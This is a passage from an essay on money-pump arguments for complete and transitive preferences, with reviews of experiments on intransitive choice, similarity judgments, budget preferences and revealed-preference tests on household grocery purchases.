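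1. Pay 1 cent and keep the apple.
2. Pay 2 cents and keep the apple.
3. Swap the apple for the orange.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay 1 cent.

At the fourth offer, the agent might keep the apple or take the orange minus 1 cent, since it prefers neither. So if it refuses the third offer, it could end up with the orange minus 1 cent, which is worse than the orange it could take now, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to the orange. A cautious agent therefore takes the orange. At the second offer, the choice is then between the apple minus 2 cents and the orange, and the agent might take either. If it refuses the first offer, it could end up with the apple minus 2 cents, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to the apple minus 1 cent, so it accepts and pays 1 cent to keep an apple it already had.

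The crucial premise is a principle of precaution, that an agent should never enter a choice that could leave it worse off and could not leave it better off. But unlike Mr. S., this agent could refuse all four offers and keep the apple without acting against a preference. It could also follow a rule of never taking anything worse than an offer it has already refused. After turning down the orange, it would not accept the orange minus 1 cent, and after turning down the apple minus 1 cent, it would not accept the apple minus 2 cents. With this rule, it has no need for precaution at the first offer.

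Gustafsson considers a version of this defense, in which an agent follows its plan as long as it does not prefer to depart from it. He replies that departing would still not be irrational. At the fourth offer, the orange without the fee is no longer available, so the agent's earlier refusal of it is no reason to refuse the orange minus a cent. In his view, even an agent that is certain it will stick to its plan must take precautions.

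This is the weakest of his main arguments. If the agent knows that it will keep the apple at the fourth offer, it seems to have little reason to pay a cent now to rule out another choice merely because that choice would also be *permissible*. *There are no coherence theorems*, published in February 2023, likewise says that an assumption crucial to the completeness pump is probably false. It also notes that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. The essay addresses people in AI safety who expect sufficiently advanced artificial agents to satisfy such axioms. That is a prediction about behavior, and the pump gives it little support if an agent can protect itself without completing its preferences.

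The argument also applies only if the preferences are actually incomplete. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) points out that someone torn between careers in law and music may instead have indeterminate preferences.

### Indifference and transitivity

If preferences are complete, every failure of transitivity produces a circle with at least one strict preference. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y as z, but x is not at least as good as z. By completeness, the agent prefers z to x. Starting with z, the agent swaps it for y, swaps y for x, and then pays to get z back. The essay *Money pumping* uses this to argue that an agent with complete preferences is immune to repeatable pumps exactly when its preferences are transitive.

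This relies on the agent agreeing to swaps between goods it values equally, and it can refuse those swaps. If the agent must strictly prefer what it receives in every swap, acyclicity is enough to protect it. The essay says that such pumps are ruled out exactly when strict preference is transitive, but transitivity is not necessary. An agent can strictly prefer A to B and B to C while valuing A and C equally, which violates transitivity without creating a cycle of strict preferences.

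Davidson and colleagues gave a simpler argument that needs no payments. Someone who thinks each item in a series is as good as the next will exchange the first for the last through a series of equal swaps, so they cannot consistently believe that the first is better than the last. But again, they might decline to swap.

Gustafsson uses small payments to turn the ties into strict preferences. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin, 2012) describes a climber who can choose between Mont Blanc (4,810 meters), Monte Rosa (4,633 meters) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 meters), and can tell two climbs apart only if their heights differ enough. He is indifferent between Mont Blanc and Monte Rosa, and between Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso, but prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso.

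Suppose he would pay more than $2 to climb Mont Blanc instead of Gran Paradiso. He then prefers Mont Blanc minus $2 to Gran Paradiso. Since he is indifferent between Gran Paradiso and Monte Rosa, he should prefer Gran Paradiso to Monte Rosa minus $1. And since he is indifferent between Monte Rosa and Mont Blanc, he should prefer Monte Rosa minus $1 to Mont Blanc minus $2, because the Mont Blanc option costs a dollar more. These three preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump works on him.

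The argument assumes that a small payment always breaks a tie, which is a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. Gustafsson replies that such a person's indifference behaves like an inability to compare, and that the pump with the apple and the orange can exploit them. So in these cases the argument for transitivity is only as strong as the disputed argument for completeness.

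Gustafsson had proposed a different method in 2010, which the 2022 book also uses. It replaces the options with bets on something like a roulette wheel with three colors:

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso |
| Second | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc |
| Third | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa |

By a plausible principle of dominance, the climber should prefer one bet to another if it is at least as good on every color and better on some color that might come up. The second bet beats the first on green, the third beats the second on blue, and the first beats the third on red, with ties on the other colors. The climber's ties and single strict preference therefore lead to a cycle of three strict preferences among the bets.

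Mongin's first objection is that the probabilities are up to the climber. If he is certain that the wheel will not stop on red, the first bet no longer beats the third, and the bets form an ordinary ranking. Mongin's second and more serious objection is that the climber's preferences may depend on what happens. Suppose he does not know how fit he will be next year. The three climbs will be equally dull if he is in excellent shape and equally horrible if he is in poor shape, so he distinguishes between them only if he is in fair shape. If the three columns of the table stand for excellent, poor and fair shape, only the last column matters. The second bet then beats the first, the other two comparisons are ties, and there is no circle.

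Mongin argues that going back to the colored wheel does not solve this, because the climber's fitness is still uncertain whatever color comes up. This seems too quick, because if the wheel has nothing to do with his fitness, he should have the same overall preferences among the climbs on every color, and these may be just the ones he started with. The principle that one possible situation is enough also helps Gustafsson, since the climber only has to face *some* wheel that he believes in and whose colors he does not care about. Mongin's conclusion that the method is limited in scope but "by no means invalid" is fair for the 2010 version, but the extra principle in the 2022 book removes much of the limitation for anyone who accepts it.

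### Consistent rankings and consistent amounts

All these arguments concern which of two options an agent prefers. But an agent with a consistent ranking can still lose money if it trades in both directions at value differences that do not add up, as in the example of the goods at distances of 6, 7 and 10.

Suppose Mr. S.'s preferences are no longer cyclic, and he ranks the full professorship first, the associate post second and the assistant post third. He will trade in either direction at $20 for each promotion, but at only $30 for the two together. The dean can therefore sell him the two promotions separately for $40, then pay him $30 to return to the assistant post, gaining $10 every round.

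The circle reappears if we rank combinations of posts and money. For the reformed Mr. S.:

- the full professorship minus $38 is better than the associate post minus $19, because he pays only $19 more for a promotion worth $20
- the associate post minus $19 is better than the assistant post
- the assistant post is better than the full professorship minus $31, because the difference is worth only $30 to him
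- the full professorship minus $31 is better than the full professorship minus $38

The last item is worse than the first when the two are compared directly, so the four preferences form a cycle and the argument for acyclicity applies to them. Inconsistent amounts for posts are therefore inconsistent rankings of combinations of posts and money.

This depends on Mr. S. ranking the jobs the same way whichever one he currently holds. People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Mr. S. might pay $20 for each of the two promotions but want $45 to give up both, in which case the dean would lose $5 a round.

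The amounts must add up exactly if Mr. S. has one complete and transitive ranking of posts with money, and each difference between posts is worth the same sum however much money he has. The last condition often fails. Suppose he scores the assistant, associate and full posts 0, 1 and 2, and values each outcome at the post's score plus the square root of his cash in dollars. If he has $100, his cash contributes 10. To accept a demotion of one rank, he needs it to contribute 11, which takes $121, so he wants $21. To accept a demotion of two ranks, he needs it to contribute 12, which takes $144, so he wants $44, which is more than twice $21.

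Starting with $100, he would ask for $21 to accept either single demotion but $44 to accept the double demotion, which is more than $21 + $21. His prices violate the triangle inequality, yet nobody can money-pump him. Every trade he accepts keeps his total score the same or raises it, so he can never return to the same post with less money. If he gave up the two ranks one at a time, he would ask for $21 and then $23, because he would then be richer, again $44 in total.

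## Choice models that break the triangle inequality, and the tests of them

Mr. S.'s last set of prices broke the triangle inequality, but nobody could money-pump him, because he still had a single ranking of posts and money. Some theories of choice break the inequality and leave the agent without such a ranking. In these theories, an agent compares two options part by part and adds up the results, rather than valuing each option separately.

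### Comparing options one part at a time

Amos Tversky proposed the additive-difference model in 1969. An agent comparing two apartments on location and size, for example, subtracts the second apartment's score from the first's on each attribute, applies a function to each difference, and adds the results. It prefers the first apartment if the sum is positive and the second if it is negative. If the function leaves every difference unchanged, comparing the apartments' total scores gives the same preference, so the agent has a value function. If the function exaggerates or understates large differences, the agent may not have one. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tversky proved preferences transitive under this model only in restricted cases, such as when the options differ in a single attribute.

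Regret theory, which David Bell and the team of Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, applies a similar idea to bets. Here the parts are states of the world, such as rain and sunshine. Let Ψ(x,y) be the advantage of getting x in some state when the other bet would have given y. Seen from the other side, this is a disadvantage of the same size, so Ψ(y,x) = −Ψ(x,y). If the states have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the agent prefers bet A to bet B when

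p₁Ψ(a₁,b₁) + … + pₙΨ(aₙ,bₙ) > 0.

What sets the theory apart is an assumption called regret aversion, which Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, states as follows. For any outcomes with x better than y and y better than z,

Ψ(x,z) > Ψ(x,y) + Ψ(y,z).

In other words, missing out on $100 is worse than missing out on $50 twice. In the special case of expected utility theory, Ψ(x,y) = u(x) − u(y), so the two sides are equal.

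For sums of money, the absolute value of Ψ satisfies every metric axiom except the triangle inequality, which fails for every three distinct sums. Jalas wanted to exclude this failure.

### Three bets in a circle

*A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015) used bets with the following structure. The three states are equally likely, and the numbers are utilities.

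| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 10, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent among the bets. Suppose the agent squares each difference and keeps its sign, so that a difference of 2 counts as 4 and a difference of −1 counts as −1.

| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Sum of differences | Sum of signed squares |
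|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| B against C | −1 | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| C against A | −1 | −1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

This agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the utilities are dollars, it would pay up to 24 cents for each swap to a bet it prefers, because 1.76² is still slightly more than 1.24² + 1.24². Three swaps at that price would return it to its first bet with 72 cents less.

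In this example, the triangle inequality fails within each state but holds for the overall distances between the bets. Dividing the last column by 3 gives an overall advantage of 2/3 in every comparison, so the three bets are equally far apart, like the stamp collector's stamps.

An agent could also ignore the sizes of the differences and prefer whichever bet does better in more states. Under this majority rule, B beats A in states 2 and 3, C beats B in states 1 and 3, and A beats C in states 1 and 2, so the cycle now runs in the opposite direction. This happens even though majority rule puts any two distinct outcomes at distance 1, which is the discrete metric and satisfies all four axioms.

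In fact, any departure from exact additivity produces a circle. Take three outcomes x, y and z, and let the bets in three equally likely states be (x,y,z), (y,z,x) and (z,x,y). Comparing the first bet with the second gives

Ψ(x,y) + Ψ(y,z) + Ψ(z,x).

Comparing the second with the third, or the third with the first, gives the same three terms in a different order. Each bet is better than the next if their sum is positive, and worse if it is negative. The same sum determines whether an exchange cycle is profitable. As with exchange, the triangle inequality rules out one direction of the cycle and allows the other.

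### Why someone might choose this way

Each preference in the first circle has an understandable motive, which is to avoid the larger possible regret. For example, someone who chooses B over A may get 2 in a state where A would have given them 4, whereas someone who chooses A never misses out on more than 1. Since what a person can regret depends on the bet they rejected, it is not obvious that the three choices should fit a single ranking. Humphrey adds that a person with such preferences might recognize an attempt to money-pump them and refuse to take part.

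If regret is a real harm, however, getting 2 after turning down 4 is worse than getting 2 after turning down 3. The preferences may then not be circular, because "B" is a different option in each comparison. Gustafsson's rule was meant to settle whether an agent may distinguish outcomes in this way.

*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) describes a case that does not depend on anyone's feelings. A broker earns a reward for choosing the portfolio that performs best. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. The results are independent. A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3. But C beats A with probability 5/9, because it wins whenever it pays $5 million (probability 1/3) or when it pays $2 million and A pays $1 million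 (probability 2/9). A broker who relied on transitivity would choose A over C and have the smaller chance of the reward.

The example is a weaker defense of circular preferences than it looks. The broker wants the reward and always prefers a higher chance of getting it. The circle arises only because each portfolio's chance of winning depends on its rival. If all three compete at once, A comes first with probability 4/9, C with 3/9 and B with 2/9, so A is clearly the best choice.

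### Testing for regret

Early evidence of circular choices came mainly from preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Such reversals might come from the way people set prices, so Loomes, Starmer and Sugden designed an experiment in which the known problems with pricing could not produce systematic circles (*Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, 1991). They still found circles, mostly in the direction that regret theory predicts.

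One set of their bets appears in Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*. A numbered ticket determines the prize:

| Bet | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that cubes each difference prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. This set produced the most circular choices of any that Loomes and colleagues used, at 28%.

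But the experiment changed how it displayed a bet from one comparison to another. When people compared A with B, they saw three groups of tickets, so B's prize of 7.50 appeared twice. When they compared B with C, tickets 31–100 formed one group and the prize appeared once. Other experiments had found that people give a prize more weight when it appears in two places, an effect called event-splitting. This would make B look better against A than against C. A's low prize of 3 also appeared twice against B but once against C.

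Birnbaum and Schmidt show that this is enough to produce the circle. Their formula values each bet separately, but the value depends on how the bet is displayed. In the first choice, it values B at 5.33 and A at 4.33; in the second, C at 5.00 and B at 3.79; and in the third, A at 5.01 and C at 5.00. The formula involves no regret, and it would rank the bets consistently if each were always displayed the same way.

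Chris Starmer and Sugden later controlled for event-splitting. Humphrey reports their results for a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and a certain £4. With the original display, 12.2% of people made the circular choices that regret theory predicts, and 2.2% made circular choices in the opposite direction. When each prize appeared equally often in every choice, the figures were 11.1% and 3.3%, so event-splitting seemed to make little difference. Humphrey objected that different people saw the two displays and that the second group was apparently more cautious, which could have hidden an effect of event-splitting. But Humphrey's own experiment also produced circular choices that event-splitting could not explain.

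Regret aversion, which gives extra weight to large differences, also fails to explain why cycles occur in both directions. It allows them in only one, but Day and Loomes (2010), in *Conflicting violations of transitivity and where they may lead us*, found that people from the same sample produced both kinds under the same experimental conditions.

### Slips and changes of mind

People whose preferences are not circular can still give circular answers by mistake. Suppose someone prefers C to B, B to A, and C to A. If they slip only in the last choice, they appear to have the circular preferences that regret theory predicts. They would have to slip in both of the other choices to produce the opposite circle. Random errors can therefore make one circle much more common than the other. With another set of bets from 1991, 46 of 200 people chose in the circle that regret theory predicts and nobody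 chose in the opposite one. Birnbaum and Schmidt found that the answers for this set fit a population with no circular preferences if the error rates in the three choices were 1%, 9% and 31%.

Researchers can estimate the error rates independently by repeating each choice. If someone errs with probability e each time, they give two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). Birnbaum and Schmidt gave the three bets to 314 students in California and presented every choice twice. About 23% chose differently between A and B the second time, which implies an error rate of about 13.5%.

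On the first set of questions, about 8% of the students made the circular choices that regret theory predicts, and on the second, 7% did. Only two students did so both times. After allowing for errors, Birnbaum and Schmidt estimated that 3% had circular preferences in either direction, which was not reliably different from zero. Among 103 students in Hannover, the estimates were 7% for these bets and 2% for another set. Both were reliably above zero, but the first was far below the 28% of people who made circular choices with the same bets in 1991.

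People may also have different preferences at different times. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places three times a week. She chooses the alumni center over the library in 20 cases out of 30, the library over the coffee shop in 20 out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 out of 30. Her preferences seem circular, but she simply picks the place nearer to where she has been teaching:

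| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

She has a transitive ranking every day, and only her majority choices form a circle.

If choices come from a mixture of rankings, the probability of choosing z over x cannot exceed the probability of choosing z over y plus that of choosing y over x, because any ranking that puts z above x must also put z above y or y above x. Psychologists also call this condition the triangle inequality. It has the same form as the directed inequality for exchange costs, but it restricts how often people choose one option over another, not how much more they value it.

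Another adviser chose the alumni center over the library 90% of the time and the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time. If a mixture of rankings produced his choices, he would choose the coffee shop over the alumni center at most 10% + 10% = 20% of the time. No mixture of rankings could explain a rate of 30%.

This criticism applies to Tversky's own 1969 experiment, which Ranyard and colleagues describe in detail. Tversky used five lotteries, each with a slightly better chance of winning than the last but a smaller prize. He expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and so choose the larger prize when comparing neighboring lotteries, but the better chance when comparing the first and last. In a first session, 8 of 18 students did this. Those eight then chose between every pair of lotteries 20 times over five weekly sessions. For five of them, the majority choices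 appeared to form cycles too consistently to be chance.

Later researchers found an error in Tversky's statistical test. Under a corrected version, only one of the eight students had reliably circular majority choices, though more accurate methods have since raised the number to three. Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether mixtures of transitive rankings could explain Tversky's data and the results of many other studies. They found violations of this model about as often as chance alone would produce them.

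They also criticize measuring inconsistency by counting circles. Suppose someone prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is preferring 0 over 2, there is one circle of three numbers. If it is preferring 0 over 101, there are 100 such circles.

However, someone with intransitive preferences can still pass the mixture test. A person who had one circular pattern half the time and the reverse pattern the other half would choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, and so would pass. Butler and Pogrebna note that Birnbaum made this general point about the test in 2011.

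Ranyard and colleagues instead compared specific models, using Tversky's data and four replications. For two-thirds of the participants about whom their models made predictions, the best-fitting model predicted circular majority choices. For about 20% of all participants, an additive-difference model fit better than one in which people ignore small differences. The same data can evidently fit both transitive and intransitive models, so failing to reject transitivity is weak evidence for it.

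### Bets fitted to each person

An experiment can also miss circular preferences by using the wrong bets. A regret-averse person chooses in a circle only if the prizes are close enough in overall value, and the right prizes differ from person to person. Baillon and colleagues therefore constructed separate bets for each of 54 students in Rotterdam.

They first found a series of sums that were equally spaced in value for each student. For example, they looked for the sum x₁ that made a student indifferent between these two bets:

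- x₁ with probability 1/3 and €11 with probability 2/3
- €20 with probability 1/3 and €16 with probability 2/3

In regret theory, the probability-weighted advantage of x₁ over €20 then equals the probability-weighted disadvantage of €11 against €16. Replacing €20 with x₁ and repeating the procedure gives the next sum, x₂, whose advantage over x₁ equals that of x₁ over €20. On average, the series was €20, €33, €45.50, €60.90, €75.60, €90.40.

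Baillon and colleagues then measured how much weight students gave to large differences. They excluded four students whose answers suggested confusion. Of the remaining 50 students, 35 gave extra weight to large differences, as regret aversion requires. In the average data, the weight of a difference between sums was roughly the difference raised to the power 1.67, so doubling a difference more than tripled its weight.

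Finally, each student made choices from 14 sets of three bets built from their own series. One set had the structure of bets A, B and C above, with x₂ in place of 2, x₃ in place of 3, and so on. In that set, only three of the 50 students chose in the circle that regret theory predicts, and two chose in the opposite one. Across the 14 sets, between 6% and 20% of students chose in a circle, with neither direction clearly more common. In simulations of regret-averse people who sometimes made errors, the share always exceeded 25%, and was about 50% under realistic assumptions.

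This is strong evidence against regret theory as a general account of choice, but some people may still have such preferences. Among the students most likely to make cyclic choices, those with more regret aversion made them somewhat more often, as the theory predicts. The study also measured regret aversion using bets with two prizes but tested the theory using bets with three, which may have led students to simplify the later choices.

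Prospect theory can also explain the answers in this experiment that seemed to show regret aversion, and it predicted the later choices better. It values each bet separately but gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The apparent failure of the triangle inequality may therefore have come from how people weighted the probabilities, rather than from extra weight on large differences in value.

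Butler and Pogrebna looked for circles elsewhere and found many more. They gave 100 students at Warwick ten sets of three lotteries based on the portfolio puzzle, and an eleventh set as a control. The students chose in circles 26.5% of the time in the ten sets and 6% of the time in the control. The most effective set was this one, with three equally likely prizes in pounds:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
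| X | 15, 15, 3 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 |

Most students preferred Y to X (71.5%), Z to Y (64.5%) and X to Z (73%). On average, 59% made choices that formed a cycle, and 26 students chose the same cycle both times. Mixtures of transitive rankings can produce cycles at most 8/27 of the time (about 30%).

Butler and Pogrebna also had students choose from all three lotteries at once. If students had a mixture of transitive rankings, they could not choose Y from all three more often than they chose it over Z. They chose Y over Z 35.5% of the time, but chose it from all three 48.5% of the time. Random error and changing preferences therefore seem unable to explain the choices in this set of lotteries.

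But the results do not clearly support regret theory either. Applying the cubes from the earlier example to every combination of prizes ranks Z first, Y second and X third, with no circle. The opposite theory, that people choose the lottery more likely to pay more, predicts a circle in the wrong direction. The effect also depends heavily on the prizes. When Butler and Pogrebna changed X's lowest prize to £5 and Z's prizes to £30, £3 and £3, the number of circular patterns fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. They had included the set that produced the most circular patterns after 19 of 27 people chose in circles in a pilot, so its results are little evidence of how common circular preferences are in general.

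A more recent study found few circles in choices without risk. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) asked people in Israel to compare possible public budgets. In one poll, 76 people made choices within four groups of three budgets, and 69 of them had no circle in any group. Someone answering at random would have no circle in all four groups about 32% of the time.

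### Judgments of similarity

All these experiments test the triangle inequality through its consequences for choice. Psychologists have tested it more directly by asking people how different two things are. In 1977, Tversky questioned whether such judgments behave like distances. In his best-known example, Jamaica seemed similar to Cuba because both are in the Caribbean, and Cuba seemed similar to Russia because both were communist, yet Jamaica and Russia seemed very different.

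Ratings alone cannot show whether differences satisfy the triangle inequality unless we know what zero means on the scale. Suppose someone rates the differences between three options as 2, 2 and 9. These ratings violate the inequality, since 9 is more than 2 + 2. But adding 10 to each gives 12, 12 and 19, which satisfy it and keep the same order and spacing.

Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, tested the inequality together with the assumption that distances along a straight path add up exactly, so that adding a constant to every distance could not make the data fit. They used pictures of house plants, parallelograms, faces and bar charts, each varying in two attributes that people could easily consider separately. People judged things that differed in both attributes to be more different than the two assumptions together allow. At least one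 of the assumptions must therefore be false for such things, but the result does not show which.

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, relied on a common psychological law in which similarity falls exponentially with distance, s = e^(−d). The triangle inequality then becomes a rule about products:

s(x,z) ≥ s(x,y) × s(y,z).

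Suppose someone rates the similarity of Jamaica and Cuba as 7 on a scale from 1 to 9, Cuba and Russia as 6, and Jamaica and Russia as 2. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these ratings become 0.75, 0.625 and 0.125. The product of the first two is about 0.47, far more than 0.125, so the ratings break the rule that the third similarity must be at least the product of the first two.

Yearsley and colleagues recruited 431 people online and analyzed the similarity ratings of 388. Random ratings would violate the triangle inequality 25% of the time. People's ratings violated it reliably more often than that for 4 of 19 sets of countries and 10 of 21 sets of other things. The rates were 41% for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and 59% for a razor, a knife and a fork. The researchers chose sets that seemed likely to produce violations, so these rates do not show how common violations are in general. The results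 also depend on the rating scale. The lowest rating is converted to a similarity of zero, which means an infinite distance, so a person who gives that rating to only one pair in a set violates the inequality.

Similarity differs from closeness in value, since a person might find a razor and a fork very different but be willing to pay the same for each. Still, the examples suggest that value differences could violate the triangle inequality if people compare different pairs on different attributes. People judge Jamaica and Cuba by location but Cuba and Russia by politics, much as Mr. S. considered rank in some comparisons and salary in others.

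### Distance from an ideal budget

The polls by Amster and colleagues bear more directly on value because they concern what people prefer. Each person first divided a budget of 100 among areas such as defense, education and health as they thought best, then chose between pairs of other budgets. Many theories of public budgeting assume that people prefer whichever budget is closer to their ideal by some measure of distance.

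Common measures of this kind treat all areas alike and treat an increase like a cut of the same size, but most people did not. When Amster and colleagues moved the same deviations from one area to another, only 8 of 73 people kept all their preferences. When they turned increases into cuts and vice versa, only 3 of 61 did.

Testing the triangle inequality was harder, because it requires adding two distances. Amster and colleagues used budgets covering two years. For someone whose ideal is (30, 30, 40), the choice might be:

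| Option | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One large deviation | (30, 30, 40) | (10, 40, 50) |
| Two smaller deviations | (20, 40, 40) | (20, 30, 50) |

The large deviation, (−20, +10, +10), is the sum of the two smaller ones, (−10, +10, 0) and (−10, 0, +10). By the triangle inequality, its size cannot exceed the sum of their sizes. If people add up their dissatisfaction over the two years, and dissatisfaction equals distance, they should find one large deviation at least as good as two small ones. Only 17 of 88 people met the criterion for satisfying the inequality. Forty-four of the 88 chose the same type of option at least 75% of the time, and about 73% of this group's choices were for the two smaller deviations. When the polls were about city rather than national budgets, preferences were about evenly split.

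The result seems to be more about dissatisfaction than about distance. In straight-line distance, the large deviation measures about 24.5 and the two small ones total about 28.3. But if dissatisfaction grows with the *square* of distance, the large deviation counts as 600 and the small ones as 200 each, so the small ones are better. Someone could therefore judge budgets by a valid metric and still prefer two small deviations. Some metrics also allow ties. If we add up the changes to each area, both options in the table deviate by 40 in total, and either choice is consistent with the triangle inequality.

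The test also assumes that people judge each year separately, and Amster and colleagues call their solution preliminary. In an earlier poll of 39 people, about two-thirds consistently preferred their ideal budget in one year to a budget that balanced out the other year's deviation. But 24 of the 39 always wanted their ideal budget in the first year, which suggests they did not give the two years equal weight.

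Even if the test worked perfectly, it would measure only how far each budget is from one person's ideal, not the value difference between two goods. Two budgets equally far from the ideal in different directions may be far from each other. A person who ranks budgets by dissatisfaction also has a single number for each budget, so their preferences cannot form a cycle, whether the number is a distance or its square.

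## Money pumps in consumer spending data

Economists can search for money pumps in shopping records, which capture a far more common kind of choice than the choice between specially designed lotteries. The records show what people bought and what else they could have bought at the same prices, so economists don't need to ask anyone to trade in a circle.

### What a purchase reveals

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, economists say the first basket is revealed preferred to the other. The preference is strict if the other basket would have cost less, because the shopper could have bought it and kept the difference. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that revealed preferences never form a cycle in which any step is strict.

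Two purchases are enough to violate it. Suppose a shopper buys mostly apples when apples are expensive and mostly pears when pears are expensive:

| Price of an apple and a pear | Basket bought (apples, pears) | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2, $1 | (4, 1) | $9 | $6 |
| $1, $2 | (1, 4) | $9 | $6 |

Each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other. An arbitrageur who buys fruit at the same prices could profit by supplying this shopper. In the first period she would buy (1, 4) for $6 and sell the shopper (4, 1) for $9. In the second she would buy (4, 1) for $6 and sell (1, 4) for $9. She would end with the same stock of fruit and $6 more. The shopper could have kept that $6 by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order, for $12 instead of $18.

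Sidney Afriat showed in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. A shopper who passes the test therefore behaves like someone with a single consistent ranking of baskets.

### A stricter test

With more periods, the arbitrageur has more ways to trade. Let p^t be the prices in period t, x^t the basket the shopper bought, and p^t·x the cost of a basket x at those prices. In each period the arbitrageur sells the shopper x^t and buys x^σ(t), where σ reassigns the observed baskets to the periods and uses each basket once. Her profit is the sum over all periods of

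p^t·(x^t − x^σ(t)).

If no reassignment makes this sum positive, the purchases satisfy cyclical monotonicity.

Cyclical monotonicity is the earlier condition that no exchange cycle has a positive sum, applied to purchases. If a dollar is always worth the same to the shopper, buying x^t instead of x shows that x^t is worth at least p^t·(x^t − x) more than x. In the fruit example, (4, 1) must be worth at least $3 more than (1, 4), and (1, 4) at least $3 more than (4, 1), which is impossible. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) collects earlier proofs that cyclical monotonicity holds exactly when there is a utility function U such that every purchase maximizes U(x) − p^t·x. Such a shopper can value a second mug less than the first, but must value every dollar the same.

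Any violation of GARP also violates cyclical monotonicity, because the arbitrageur never loses on a step of the circle and gains on at least one. The reverse is not true. Suppose apples and pears cost $1 each and a shopper buys one of each. Later the shopper is richer, apples cost $2, and the shopper buys five of each. The arbitrageur's profit is

(2 − 10) + (15 − 3) = −8 + 12 = 4.

Yet GARP holds, because the shopper spent only $2 in the first period, when the larger basket cost $10. Someone who always eats one apple with one pear, and spends as much on fruit as they can afford, would buy these baskets.

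The positive sum comes from the change in income. The later purchase shows that four more apples and four more pears were worth at least $12 to the shopper, who had earlier declined to pay $8 for them. This is a contradiction only if a dollar was worth the same both times. If a dollar was worth λ₁ in period 1 and λ₂ in period 2, the purchases require −8λ₁ + 12λ₂ ≤ 0, which holds if a dollar was worth at least 1.5 times as much when the shopper was poorer. Valuing the dollars differently doesn't help with the shopper who bought mostly the expensive fruit, because 3λ₁ + 3λ₂ ≤ 0 has no solution with positive values. In general, purchases satisfy GARP when each period's dollar can be given a positive value so that no sum is positive, while cyclical monotonicity requires those values to be equal.

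Changes in taste can have the same effect. Lanier and colleagues describe a consumer who buys one unit each of two festive goods when they cost $1 each, and two units of each during the festive season, when they cost $2 each. The arbitrageur would make $2 from this consumer, even though buying more for a holiday isn't irrational.

### The money pump index

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a shopper who wastes a cent fails just as one who wastes $100 does. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) therefore measures how serious each violation is. Its money pump index is the arbitrageur's profit on a cycle that violates GARP, divided by what the consumer spent on the baskets in that cycle. For the first fruit shopper, the index is 6/18, or about 33%.

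An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, measures how much the shopper's budgets would have to shrink before the revealed preferences stopped forming a circle. It can miss large losses, because breaking the weakest step is enough to break the circle. In one version of an example by Echenique and colleagues, three purchases costing $0.10, $0.10 and $1 form a circle. Two of the steps are exact ties, so the slightest reduction breaks the circle and Afriat's index shows almost no inconsistency. But at the third step the shopper pays $1 when the next basket costs 1 cent, so the money pump index is 0.99/1.20, or about 83%.

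They applied their index to the grocery purchases of 494 households at four stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. The data came from checkout scanners and covered categories such as cereal, coffee, eggs and ice cream. To reduce the effect of stockpiling, they added up each household's purchases within each of 26 four-week periods.

Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP, and all but one of them had a violation between two periods. Most earlier studies of spending had found few violations, partly because people's budgets changed much more than prices did. If in the second period a shopper can afford everything she could afford in the first, and more, the two purchases cannot contradict each other. Supermarket prices change often enough to make contradictions possible.

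The violations were mostly small. The index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213, and only a handful of households had a typical violation above 10%. The index was higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households. Seasonal changes in taste did not seem to be responsible. When Echenique and colleagues compared ice cream with all other food, the index was 1.52% between summer and winter but 2.16% between winter and spring. However, stores tend to cut prices when demand peaks, which could hide a change in tastes.

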